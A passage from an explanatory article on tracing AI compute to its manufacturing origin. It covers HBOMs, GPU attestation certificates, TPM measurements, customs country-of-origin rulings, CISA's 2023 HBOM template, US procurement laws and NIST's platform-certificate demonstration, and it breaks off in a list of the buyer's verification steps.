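# Hardware bills of materials, attestation certificates and firmware hashes for tracing AI compute to its manufacturing origin

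## What it means to trace an AI server to where it was made

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a structured list of a product's physical parts, with the maker and place of manufacture of each. It is one of several tools for establishing a computer's provenance, which covers where its parts came from, who assembled it, who has held it and what anyone has changed. The other tools are cryptographic. Modern chips hold secret keys that they can use to identify themselves, and they can compute hashes, which serve as digital fingerprints, of their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. The hope is that these tools together will let a buyer, a regulator or a treaty inspector trace an AI server back to the factories that produced it.

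Governments want such tracing largely because of export controls. The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips according to where the chips are going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters (NVIDIA, *2026 Annual Report*), so enforcement officials need to know where particular machines have ended up. One licence, from February 2026, allows small shipments of NVIDIA's H200 chip to specific customers in China and requires an inspection of the chips in the United States first. Governments also worry about sabotaged parts in their own data centres, and inspectors under any treaty that limited AI would have to identify the chips they were counting. AI companies want tracing because they put valuable models and private data on machines in other people's buildings. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) called for industry and academia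 to develop security features for AI chips so that outsiders could check developers' claims about privacy and security.

### One server, many factories

An AI server might contain eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most AI computation, and Blackwell is the generation before NVIDIA's newest, Rubin. NVIDIA, based in California, designs the GPU and hires other companies for every phase of manufacturing.

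The first step is fabrication, in which a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, prints circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer yields many separate pieces, called dies. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for Blackwell, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that fabrication happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The foundry for most leading AI chips is easy to identify, because TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity in Epoch AI's two most advanced wafer categories. It is harder for outsiders to tell which TSMC plant made a given die, and for whom.

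Each GPU also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and NVIDIA buys memory from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. A packaging plant then joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon called the interposer, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. A substrate underneath connects the silicon to the circuit board. In October 2026, NVIDIA named three substrate suppliers: Ibiden, which is expanding a plant in Japan; Unimicron in Taiwan; and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, which was just becoming a supplier.

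One Blackwell package holds two GPU dies and eight memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. The eight-GPU server therefore contains 16 GPU dies and 64 memory stacks, plus ordinary components. One Taiwanese company, KYEC, tests nearly all of NVIDIA's chips, though new test sites in the United States and Singapore should reach volume production in 2027.

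Contract manufacturers then assemble and test the final products. NVIDIA's annual report names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for this work. In a server of this type, the eight packages go onto one large board, and a server builder then adds the central processors, network cards, storage, power supplies and cooling. NVIDIA lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec among its Taiwanese systems partners. These firms also build outside Taiwan. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) describes server builders speeding up their expansion in the United States and Mexico, and Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA Unveils Plans to Ramp Up American Manufacturing of AI Supercomputers* describes two planned Texas plants, Foxconn's in Houston and Wistron's in Dallas.

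Often a company other than NVIDIA then sells the server. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, any of which may resell the machine to the firm that runs the data centre, which may in turn rent it out. There can therefore be one or two companies between the last buyer in NVIDIA's sales records and the data centre where its chips are running.

All this is for a fairly simple machine. NVIDIA began shipping its newer Vera Rubin racks in volume in the third quarter of 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It counts hundreds of partners behind them, across more than 350 factories and 30 countries. A complete parts list for one of those racks would need honest entries from companies that may never have dealt with each other.

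Even a single chip can have several correct places of origin. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported that TSMC had begun fabricating a Blackwell-generation GPU in Arizona and that the dies were then flown to Taiwan for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, found the same gap in American packaging that month. TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, have signed a ten-year agreement meant to close it, but Amkor is still developing its Arizona site. In the meantime, a chip can have an American die, a Taiwanese package, Korean memory and a Japanese substrate. Either "Made in America" or "made in Taiwan" would be a defensible label for it, but would tell an inspector little.

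NVIDIA buys the same kind of part from competing suppliers, so two servers with the same model number may contain memory from different companies. A parts list for the model can only name the possible suppliers. Identifying which of them supplied the parts in a particular server requires a record of that individual unit.

### Four questions inside one word

People who ask about a server's provenance may have any of four questions in mind:

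1. Is the device genuine?
2. Which factories made its parts?
3. Has anyone changed it since?
4. Where is it now?

These questions are easy to confuse because in an ordinary sale they usually all have good answers. When someone misbehaves, one answer can be bad while the others remain good. A smuggled server is typically genuine, with parts from the expected factories and untouched firmware, but it is in the wrong country. A server in the right building, with the right parts, may be running firmware that an intruder has replaced. And confirming that a GPU is genuine doesn't show which of three memory makers supplied its stacks, since NVIDIA would vouch for the chip in any case.

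Cloud operators already keep some of these questions separate. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security chips, describes an operator's checks. The hardware checks cover whether an approved vendor made the device, whether the device appeared where it should have in the supply chain, and whether it is in the expected data centre. A separate set of checks covers whether the software is the right version. Operators can do this because they choose the vendors and run the buildings. Their customers can see very little of this, and a foreign government can see even less.

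### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function computes a short number of fixed length from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits. If one bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A manufacturer can therefore publish the hash of a firmware image, and anyone with a copy of the image can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

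A matching hash shows that two firmware files are identical, but not whether the firmware is any good. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash becomes meaningful once it is linked to something real, such as an audit of the code. If a government compelled a cloud provider to install a doctored version, that version would still match a reference hash computed from it. A transparency log, a public record that people can add to but cannot quietly rewrite, partly addresses this problem. Publishing firmware there does not guarantee that anyone reads it, but it prevents a company from releasing a malicious version and later hiding that it did so.

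A digital signature connects data to a key. The signer has two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed at all since it was signed.

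GPUs can use digital signatures to prove their identity. The manufacturer puts a private key into each GPU, in circuitry meant never to release it. To test the GPU, a buyer sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the GPU signs with the key. A counterfeiter can copy every public document that came with the real chip, but the fake will still fail the test because it can't sign a new number without the private key. Someone who extracted the key could make a fake that passes.

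The buyer also needs to know whose public key it is. The manufacturer therefore issues an identity certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine device it made. To check the signature, the buyer needs the manufacturer's own public key. There are usually intermediate keys, each with a certificate signed by the key above it, and this certificate chain ends at a root key that the buyer has chosen to trust in advance. Cryptography can't prove that the root key is NVIDIA's, so the buyer has to trust the source it came from.

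A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not prove that the statement is true, and this is the limit that matters most for tracing hardware. Suppose a server maker signs an HBOM that gives Unimicron's plant in Taiwan as the source of a substrate, when the part really came from somewhere else. The signature is valid whether the server maker lied or a clerk copied the wrong line from a supplier's spreadsheet. In this respect an HBOM is a supplier statement, a written declaration by a company about its product, and a signature means the company cannot later deny making it.

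### Measurements, roots of trust and protected environments

A buyer who has the firmware file can easily compare hashes. Finding out which firmware a running machine loaded is harder, because a compromised machine can report the hash of the good version.

The usual way to check what software a device started with is to hash each program before it runs. When the device starts, code in permanent memory computes a hash of the next program, stores the hash where that program cannot alter it, and then starts the program. That program does the same for the next one. Each stored hash is called a measurement. The manufacturer publishes the correct measurements as reference values, and a mismatch means that the device started with different software.

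Many computers store measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. Software cannot write whatever it likes into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only extend them, by the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the new measurement and $\|$ means placing one string of bits after the other. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious firmware that starts third cannot erase its own measurement, because the code that ran second had already folded it in, and running backwards from a hash is infeasible.

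But nothing measures the component that takes the first measurement, so its correct behaviour has to be assumed. This component is called the root of trust. A TPM is not enough by itself because it records what other components send it. If the first component sends false measurements, the TPM will store and sign them.

An attestation is a signed report that a device produces about its own identity and state. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested attestation with a software-emulated TPM on a single workstation. Sokolov extended four registers with measurements, one of them a stand-in for the fingerprint of an AI model, and had the TPM sign the registers together with a nonce. The check passed with the right measurements and a new nonce. When Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid, and the check failed only because the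 registers no longer matched the reference values. When Sokolov replayed an old report in answer to a new nonce, the check failed because the report was stale. An emulated chip cannot show that real hardware resists attack, but the same logic applies to real hardware, where someone who verifies the signature and skips the comparison will accept an accurate report from a compromised machine.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds protection while the machine is running. It is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. An AI company renting the eight-GPU server could load its model into TEEs to keep the server's operator from reading it. Such protections are in commercial use. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that its GPUs now use them to handle requests in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for server-based AI tasks.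 The isolation is imperfect, and a hostile operator may still learn things from subtle leaks such as timing. The Trusted Computing Group considers this risk real enough that some customers may want to audit the operator's own software as well.

### Who does what in an attestation

Engineers have an agreed vocabulary for the parties to such a check, which comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most of the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document that sets no binding protocol. The document defines five roles that matter here.

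Suppose the AI company renting the server will send the key to decrypt its model only if the server's hardware and firmware pass verification. Each GPU is an attester, which produces evidence about itself. As the endorser, NVIDIA issues the identity certificate to vouch that the signing key is inside a real chip. NVIDIA is also the reference value provider for the GPU's firmware, while the server maker would supply the values for the motherboard. A verifier checks the signatures and the certificate chain, then compares the measurements with the reference values. The AI company is the relying party, which uses the verifier's result to decide whether to release the key.

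The trustworthiness of a server with eight GPUs depends on all its parts. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. Their example is a large router with many slots, where each slot produces its own evidence and a lead attester collects it, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router and sends everything to the verifier. The layout matters for provenance because good reports from eight GPUs show that eight genuine GPUs exist and are switched on, but not that they are all in the same server.

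The framework allows one organisation to fill several roles, so the relying party can end up trusting the same company in each of them. If the chipmaker certifies the key, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, then a dishonest or compromised chipmaker can pass any machine it likes. Sokolov's assessment that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier, but doesn't remove the need for it, seems right. For many customers this is still an improvement, since NVIDIA has little reason to help a cloud provider spy on them. The benefit is smaller when the cloud provider makes the chips itself, as providers increasingly do.

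A cautious verifier can also store the public keys of particular devices and accept only those, instead of accepting any device with a certificate from a given manufacturer. The buyer of the example server could record eight keys on delivery and refuse all others. Birkholz and colleagues recommend considering this because someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways a remote party cannot, so an owner may reasonably trust a GPU in its own building but not an identical one in somebody else's.

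These checks are useful only if a failure has consequences. The Trusted Computing Group warns about verifiers whose results go into a log that nobody reads. It also warns about the opposite problem. If operators scrap machines that fail, a bug in the attestation system can make them throw away hardware worth millions, and operators who have seen enough false alarms will be tempted to ignore a real one.

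### What each tool can establish about the server

Here is how the tools line up against the four questions, for the eight-GPU server.

| Tool | Is it genuine? | Which factories made its parts? | Has anyone changed it? | Where is it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOM | No; anyone can copy a list | Yes, on the supplier's word | Only if someone compares the list with the machine | No |
| Firmware hash and reference value | No; a counterfeiter can copy both | No | Yes for that firmware, if the hash comes from a component the checker trusts | No |
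| Identity certificate and fresh signature | Yes, for the chip that holds the key | Only if the manufacturer wrote it into a signed record | No | No |
| Attestation with measurements | Yes, for the chip that signs | Only if the manufacturer wrote it into a signed record | Yes, for whatever the device measures | No |
| TEE | Through its attestation | No | It shields running code from the operator; its attestation covers the code it loaded | No |

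Suppose the server arrives at a data centre in Ohio. Each GPU signs a fresh nonce, the certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root key, and the measurements match. The buyer has good evidence that the eight GPUs are genuine and started with the published firmware. But if someone at a warehouse had replaced a network card with a doctored one that has no key and takes no part in the attestation, all these checks would still pass. A technician who opened the server and compared its parts with the HBOM might catch the replacement, provided that the HBOM covers network cards and records serial numbers.

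A chip cannot detect where it was made, so a person or machine at the factory has to record its origin. A cryptographic signature protects the record after that, but it cannot show that the record was accurate when it was signed. An investigator who doubts the record must look for physical evidence, for instance by opening the package and examining the die.

The location column is empty in every row. A GPU moved from Ohio to Shenzhen would present the same certificate and measurements, and the verifier would still accept it. Locating it requires evidence from outside the attestation, such as how long its replies take to arrive or an in-person check of its serial number.

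## The US government's 2023 template for a hardware bill of materials

Of the tools in the previous section, only the HBOM is meant to name the factories behind every part of a machine. The US government's template for writing one is *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in September 2023. A working group of officials and companies wrote it, with co-chairs from Verizon, HP and NASA. Dell, Microsoft, Amazon and Qualcomm took part, but the list of members does not include NVIDIA, AMD or TSMC, the companies that know most about where AI chips come from.

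The template is voluntary, and vendors and purchasers may tailor it to their needs. CISA warns that using it does not make a company compliant with any US regulation, and that regulators won't necessarily accept an HBOM as evidence. An HBOM describes a product at the moment of sale, and CISA suggests that a buyer might reasonably get a new one when the vendor changes the product's version.

### What goes into the list

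CISA gives three reasons for wanting an HBOM: compliance, security and availability. Compliance means checking a product against laws, industry rules or a customer's own requirements. Security means looking for counterfeits, known vulnerabilities and parts from untrusted companies or places. Availability means finding out which products depend on a factory or region that might stop producing. CISA's example is the shutdown of Shenzhen under China's zero-Covid policy. A company with good HBOMs could have found the affected products by searching the location fields for Shenzhen.

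A good argument for using HBOMs for compliance is that governments keep changing their lists of banned companies. A supplier could declare that its product contains nothing from a banned company, but that declaration covers only the lists in force on the day it was written. A buyer who holds the HBOM can search it again after every change without going back to the supplier.

The data fields fall into seven categories. Header information covers who wrote the list, when, and for which product. Entity names and entity locations identify the companies involved and where they operate. Component part information holds part numbers and descriptions, while component part details and finished good product details hold technical facts such as version numbers. Production details include quantities, delivery times and, for chips, the generation of manufacturing process. Each use needs only some of the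 fields. CISA marks the process generation as relevant only to availability, which is odd for AI chips. Very few foundries can make the most advanced ones, so the process generation also narrows down who could have made a given die.

Many parts arrive at a factory as assemblies with parts of their own. In CISA's template, each assembly has its own HBOM, and part numbers link the HBOMs as parents and children. In CISA's example, a finished product contains an assembly, a kit and two single components, and the kit contains another assembly. This requires four HBOMs, one each for the product, the kit and the two assemblies.

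For the eight-GPU server, the top list would include the GPU board. The board's list would name eight GPU packages, and each package's list would name two dies, eight memory stacks, an interposer and a substrate. If any supplier in this chain withholds its list, the buyer can't see anything below that point.

### One GPU, filled in

The table below fills in six of CISA's fields for one Blackwell GPU from that server. In CISA's example for chips, the supplier field lists the company that sells the chip under its name, and the manufacturer field lists the foundry and the particular plant, or fab.

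| Field | Entry for one GPU | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| comp_supplier | NVIDIA | Public |
| comp_manufacturer | TSMC, and the name of the fab | The company is public; only the makers know which fab made a given die |
| comp_mfg_location | Taiwan or Arizona | The possible places are public; only the makers know which applies to this GPU |
| assy_and_test_location | Packaging in Taiwan; testing usually by KYEC | Public in outline; only the makers know the exact sites for this GPU |
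| technology_node | 4 nm | Public; NVIDIA advertises TSMC's 4NP process |
| comp_hash | An identifier for the component | Only NVIDIA, unless it passes the identifier on |

Most of the public entries are the same for every GPU of a given model. An investigator would want the private entries, which can differ between two GPUs in the same server.

CISA's template puts little pressure on suppliers to record individual units. A company that buys the same part from several suppliers can fill in the supplier_sourced_pctg field, where 0.5 means that half the supply comes from the named supplier. A buyer who had these percentages for NVIDIA's three memory suppliers would know how likely each was to have made a given stack, but not which one did. The comp_datecode field is more useful because it holds a date or lot number that a manufacturer could match against its production records.

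Ordinary part numbers don't solve the problem either, because every chip of the same type shares one. For instance, the U.S. Court of International Trade has identified the processor on NVIDIA's CMP 170HX card as a GA-100-105F-A1, but a reader can use that number only to determine the chip's type.

The name comp_hash is misleading, because CISA defines the field as "an intrinsic identifier for the component", not as a firmware hash. The sample value has 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups, the standard format of a universally unique identifier, which software often generates at random. A SHA-256 hash would have 64 digits. The name probably comes from CISA's effort to match its fields to those in software formats, where the nearest equivalent is a file checksum, which can't be computed for a physical part such as a capacitor. A buyer who receives a comp_hash for a GPU can use it to look up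 the part, but not to check what firmware the GPU is running.

### Why one country of origin is not enough

CISA's template can record five kinds of place: the brand owner's headquarters, the main assembly plant, an alternative assembly plant, the factory that made a component and, for chips, the site of packaging and testing. Some other formats have a single field for "Country of Origin". CISA warns that there is no direct conversion between the two and leaves the choice of location to whoever writes the conversion software. For the GPU in the table, one programmer might reasonably pick the fab and another the packaging plant, and their databases would then list different countries for the same chip.

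Customs officials have to pick one country of origin, because tariffs and labels depend on it. Under the US test, called substantial transformation, they ask whether a process turned the goods into a new article with a different name, character or use. They decide case by case, based on all the evidence.

A chip's country of origin is now usually the country where it was fabricated. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024) concerned 3PEAK, which designed its chips in China, had foundries in Japan or Taiwan fabricate them, and sent the wafers to China for packaging. The agency ruled that the chips came from Japan or Taiwan, reasoning that each die on a finished wafer already had its complete circuitry and that sawing, wiring and encapsulating it were comparatively minor steps.

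Officials took a different view in a 1980 decision, finding that assembly transformed a chip because the bare silicon had no functional use until someone attached wires and a casing. U.S. Customs and Border Protection reconciles the decisions by holding that origin has always followed the step that makes the chip functional, and that with newer technology this step happens in the fab. This explanation makes the 1980 decision look slightly more consistent with the later ones than it is, because a modern die is also useless to a customer until someone connects it to something.

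U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025) applies the same rule to server processors, which are much closer to AI hardware. It covers AMD's EPYC and Ryzen processors, which combine several dies in one package. Fabs in the United States or Taiwan make the dies, and plants in China, Malaysia or Taiwan package them, depending on which has capacity. Officials decided that the finished processor originates in the country where its dies were made. They did not address a package with a die from each country, though a processor with several dies could clearly have that mix.

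A chip's country of origin can change again when someone solders it to a board. PNY, which sells graphics cards, argued that its GeForce RTX 3060 card should count as Taiwanese because the NVIDIA processor was its dominant and most valuable part. *The country of origin of a graphics card* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2022) rejected this argument. Workers in China had soldered 441 components to the board, which in the agency's view turned all of them, including the processor, into a new Chinese product. Testing and programming the card in Taiwan afterwards did not change its origin. Loading firmware doesn't change a chip's origin either. The agency ruled that a microcontroller fabricated in Singapore and packaged in China did not become Korean when someone installed its firmware in Korea.

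A full AI rack can have two different origins under US trade rules. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) dealt with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, which Pegatron planned to assemble in Mexico from parts made in China, Taiwan and Vietnam. The rack holds 18 compute trays, each with two central processors and four GPUs, and the trays arrive in Mexico as Taiwanese goods. The agency decided that the trays give the rack its character, so the rack comes from Taiwan for purposes such as the US duties on Chinese goods. But under a special provision for digital processing units in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the same rack counts as North American and qualifies for preferential treatment.

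Under these rulings, a GPU die from Arizona could count as an American chip after packaging in Taiwan and as part of a Chinese product after soldering in China. These results suit the officials' purpose, which is to decide which duties apply to an article at the border. Once a process creates a new article, they no longer need the history of the old one, but someone tracing the hardware does. The rulings also rest on facts from the importer, which officials assume to be accurate and complete, though they may check them later.

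China has also settled on the fab as a chip's place of origin, but for a different reason. On April 11, 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association sent its members an urgent notice. According to SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025), the association cited customs regulations under which a chip's origin depends on a change in its four-digit tariff code. Turning a blank wafer into chips changes the code, but packaging the chips does not. The association therefore recommended that importers declare the fab's location as the origin, whether or not the chip is packaged. Importers had often relied on product labels before this, according to TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025).

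Under this rule, a chip that an American company designed and sold would count as Taiwanese if TSMC fabricated it in Taiwan. InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs* explains that firms that hire foreign foundries would therefore avoid China's retaliatory tariffs, while chips from American fabs could become more expensive in China. The two governments thus agree, as a general rule, about where a loose chip comes from, but their agreement covers only one of CISA's five kinds of place.

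Trade rules don't always depend on a chip's origin, either. The 25 percent US tariff on certain advanced computing chips that took effect on January 15, 2026 applies to imports from every country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors*. It exempts chips for use in American data centres, so an importer claiming the exemption has to know where the chip is going.

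### What CISA left for later

CISA acknowledges that its template has limits, including in its coverage of firmware. The template has fields for a component's firmware version, and CISA envisages naming the firmware's provider, but it does not provide a method for examining where the firmware came from. A server's HBOM could therefore be complete by CISA's standard without containing any hash that a buyer could compare with a firmware measurement.

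Inconsistent naming may be a worse problem. Suppliers describe the same part in different ways, and a single description can cover many parts. CISA's examples include a 64-gigabyte Samsung memory product with 21 part numbers, and the packaging company ASE, which also appears as ASE Technology Holding Co and Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. Official numbering systems for companies omit many small and foreign component makers. After a merger, the buyer may also rename all of the acquired company's parts.

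These mismatches matter because a search that misses a banned company looks the same as a search with nothing to find. A compliance officer who searches an HBOM for Hytera, a Chinese radio maker barred from selling to the US government, will find nothing if the supplier has listed the equipment under PowerTrunk, another of Hytera's brands. To catch the listing, the officer must already know that PowerTrunk belongs to Hytera.

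No one has settled who may see an HBOM, either. CISA leaves open what rights a supplier's customers have to one, what contract terms they would need if the supplier refuses, and whether HBOMs should be public or circulate only within a supply chain. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep HBOMs secret, because a full list would show competitors whom they buy from and in what proportions. To get an HBOM for the eight-GPU server, the data centre's owner might have to negotiate with the server maker, which might in turn have to negotiate with NVIDIA.

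Verification is also on CISA's list of future work. The template has no procedure for checking that an HBOM is authentic or that its entries are true. Computer makers can already sign a list of components in a platform certificate, and AMD signs HBOMs for some of its chips. These signatures can be used to check that a list is authentic, but the truth of its entries still depends on the supplier.

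CISA also acknowledges that the template needs proof-of-concept testing, and the template contains inconsistencies. For example, the entry for the template's own version number must be "1.0", but the example next to it is "0.9".

### How the file formats have moved since

HBOMs are useful at scale only if software can read them. CISA tried to match its fields to two established formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, which were both originally for the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the pieces of code in a program. The match was poor. In 2023 CISA found no equivalent in either format for any of its location fields or for a chip's process generation, so anyone who wanted to record a fab's location had to invent a custom field.

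Both formats have since expanded into hardware. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, can describe devices by component type and serial number, according to CycloneDX's *Hardware Components*. Serial numbers improve tracing because they can tie an entry to one physical part. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became the second edition of an international standard in December 2025, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) explicitly covers hardware components.

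CycloneDX announced that version 2.0 was planned for release in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval to follow in December. It will let a manufacturer record the origin of each material in a product, by region and percentage, and name the company that carried out each step from mining and smelting to assembly. Percentages suit copper, which comes from many mines, but for dies and memory stacks they would have the same weakness as CISA's percentage field.

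A less conspicuous change in version 2.0 may matter more for provenance. Each claim in a document will include its author's name, method, evidence and level of confidence. The same file could contain a manufacturer's claim that a die came from one fab and an independent auditor's claim that it came from another. Ordinary parts lists can't record such disagreements. The auditor would still need funding and the manufacturer's permission to inspect its facilities.

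SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is at an earlier stage. The first candidate for version 3.1, released on January 26, 2026, added hardware, supply chains, safety, services and operations to the model, and SPDX warned that some features might change or disappear before the final version (SPDX, 2026). *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aim as mapping the full supply chain for products and systems in critical infrastructure. The number of ways to describe how two items relate has risen from 59 to 76.

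In the project's example of tracking a chip, the fab gives each chip a unique number and records it in a shared ledger. Every distributor, manufacturer and integrator scans the chip when it changes hands, and the final customer checks the number against the ledger again. A counterfeiter could still copy a real chip's number onto a fake, and the fake would match the ledger until someone noticed the same number in two places. SPDX therefore overstates the result when it describes it as a guarantee of the chip's authenticity and source. A chip that can sign a fresh nonce is much harder to copy.

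In another hypothetical example from SPDX, NVIDIA or AMD attaches radio tags and GPS sensors to shipments of GPUs, so that a data centre receives a log of the journey. This would help detect theft in transit, but it would not track the GPUs after the customer unpacks them and throws away the box.

### Laws that need origin data

Several American laws give companies a reason to collect this information.

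The oldest of them is section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law, for fiscal year 2019. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera and certain other Chinese companies, and from their subsidiaries and affiliates. Since August 2020 another part of the section has barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment themselves. A company selling GPUs to the government could therefore be ineligible because of the security cameras in its own car park. A contractor who discovers banned equipment while performing a contract must report it within one business day.

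The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act reaches further down the supply chain. Since June 2022, US customs officials have presumed that goods made "wholly or in part" in China's Xinjiang region, or by certain listed entities, involve forced labour, and have barred them unless the importer can rebut the presumption. CISA points out that "in part" covers any component or material. A nested HBOM would be valuable partly because an importer has to account for the metals and silicon inside a server, as well as know who assembled it.

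Section 5949 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 is the law that comes closest to requiring chip provenance. It covers chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC (Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). From December 23, 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include these chips. For critical systems, the ban also covers products that use other products containing the chips, such as a ground station that controls a drone with a banned chip. Agencies may keep equipment they already own.

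The GPUs in an AI server are unlikely to cause problems under this law, because TSMC makes the dies. The risk comes from cheaper parts, such as a storage drive with YMTC memory or a small controller chip from SMIC. A server company is least likely to know who made these parts.

The FAR Council, which writes the federal government's purchasing rules, published draft rules for applying section 5949 on February 17, 2026, in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). Under the draft, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" before bidding and then certify that its products comply. It could search suppliers' and manufacturers' websites or use commercial supply-chain software. If that didn't show whether the products complied, the company would ask its suppliers to make their own inquiries and certifications. Contractors who later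 found or suspected a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it, although the statute allows up to 60 days.

The draft rule covers even the smallest purchases, but until December 23, 2028 it exempts commercial products with no alternative source. It also gives companies legal protection when they disclose a banned chip that somebody else built into a product, which is a sensible way to encourage honesty. But a certification is a supplier's statement, and the Commerce Department is considering a public list of companies that have certified their products. Other contractors could rely on that list without further inquiry unless they had reason to doubt it. Contractors could therefore accept a false statement from near the bottom of a supply chain without anyone having inspected a chip.

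Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it. The framework must address supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The section doesn't mention HBOMs. It covers AI systems and "all associated components", but the components it lists are source code, model weights, training data, algorithms and testing software. Defence officials could read the definition to include servers, and the reference to counterfeit parts supports that reading, but the law doesn't require them to ask where a GPU came from.

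Congress set a deadline only for a progress report, due within 180 days of enactment, by June 16, 2026. It set none for the framework or the contract rules. It also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Requiring a full parts list for every server would be easy to oppose on the grounds that it slows development.

Civilian agencies have even more discretion. On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew a requirement that agencies collect standard security declarations from software producers. One reason, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), was that the old policy had neglected threats from insecure hardware. The new memorandum, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), lists CISA's HBOM template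 among the documents agencies can consult and lets each agency decide whether to use it.

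## Certificates that tie a parts list to a computer: the NIST demonstration

An HBOM in CISA's format is a file separate from the machine it describes, so a dishonest seller could send a buyer an accurate list with the wrong computer. Platform certificates make this much harder because the computer's maker signs the list of components and ties it to the computer's security chip, the TPM. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried out these certificates with several manufacturers in its cybersecurity laboratory. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues report the results in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST Special Publication 1800-34, December 2022).

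### How the list gets tied to one machine

The process begins with the company that makes the TPM, such as Infineon or Nuvoton. Each TPM has an endorsement key, whose private half should never leave the chip, and the TPM maker signs an identity certificate for the public half. A buyer can use this certificate to confirm that the TPM is genuine, but not that it is in the right computer, since the TPM maker may not know which computer the chip will go into. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) refers readers to the platform certificate for that problem.

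The computer maker fits the TPM, assembles the machine and runs software that reads the details of the machine's components. The maker puts these details into a platform certificate, along with the computer's make, model and version, and signs it. The certificate also contains a reference to the TPM's identity certificate, and this reference ties the list to one machine. In an example from the NIST demonstration, HP Inc. is the issuer and the reference points to a TPM from Infineon. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), which defines version 1.1 of the format, tells companies not to issue a certificate unless they are satisfied that the computer contains that TPM.

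The parts list is optional in version 1.1. The specification puts it among the properties that are "not security related", presumably because the format is mainly meant for authenticating the TPM and the code that starts the computer. If the maker does include a list, each entry must give the component's type, manufacturer and model, but the serial number is optional. A certificate could therefore meet the specification but lack the serial numbers needed to detect that someone had swapped a memory module for another of the same model.

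Other companies often change a server before it reaches its user. Suppose an integrator adds network cards to the eight-GPU server and a reseller then adds storage. The original list is now wrong, so each company can issue a delta platform certificate. This certificate records only what that company added, modified or removed, and refers to the previous certificate. The buyer can follow these references back to the original. Neither company may replace the TPM, because that would break the link to the original certificate.

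Delta certificates also require the buyer to trust more companies. A dishonest reseller could replace a good part with a bad one and sign a delta certificate that makes the change look legitimate, though the signature would show who was responsible.

When the server arrives, the buyer has four things to do:

1. Check the signatures on the platform certificate and any delta certificates, using root keys from the companies that issued them.
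2. Check the TPM's identity certificate in the same way, using the TPM maker's root key.
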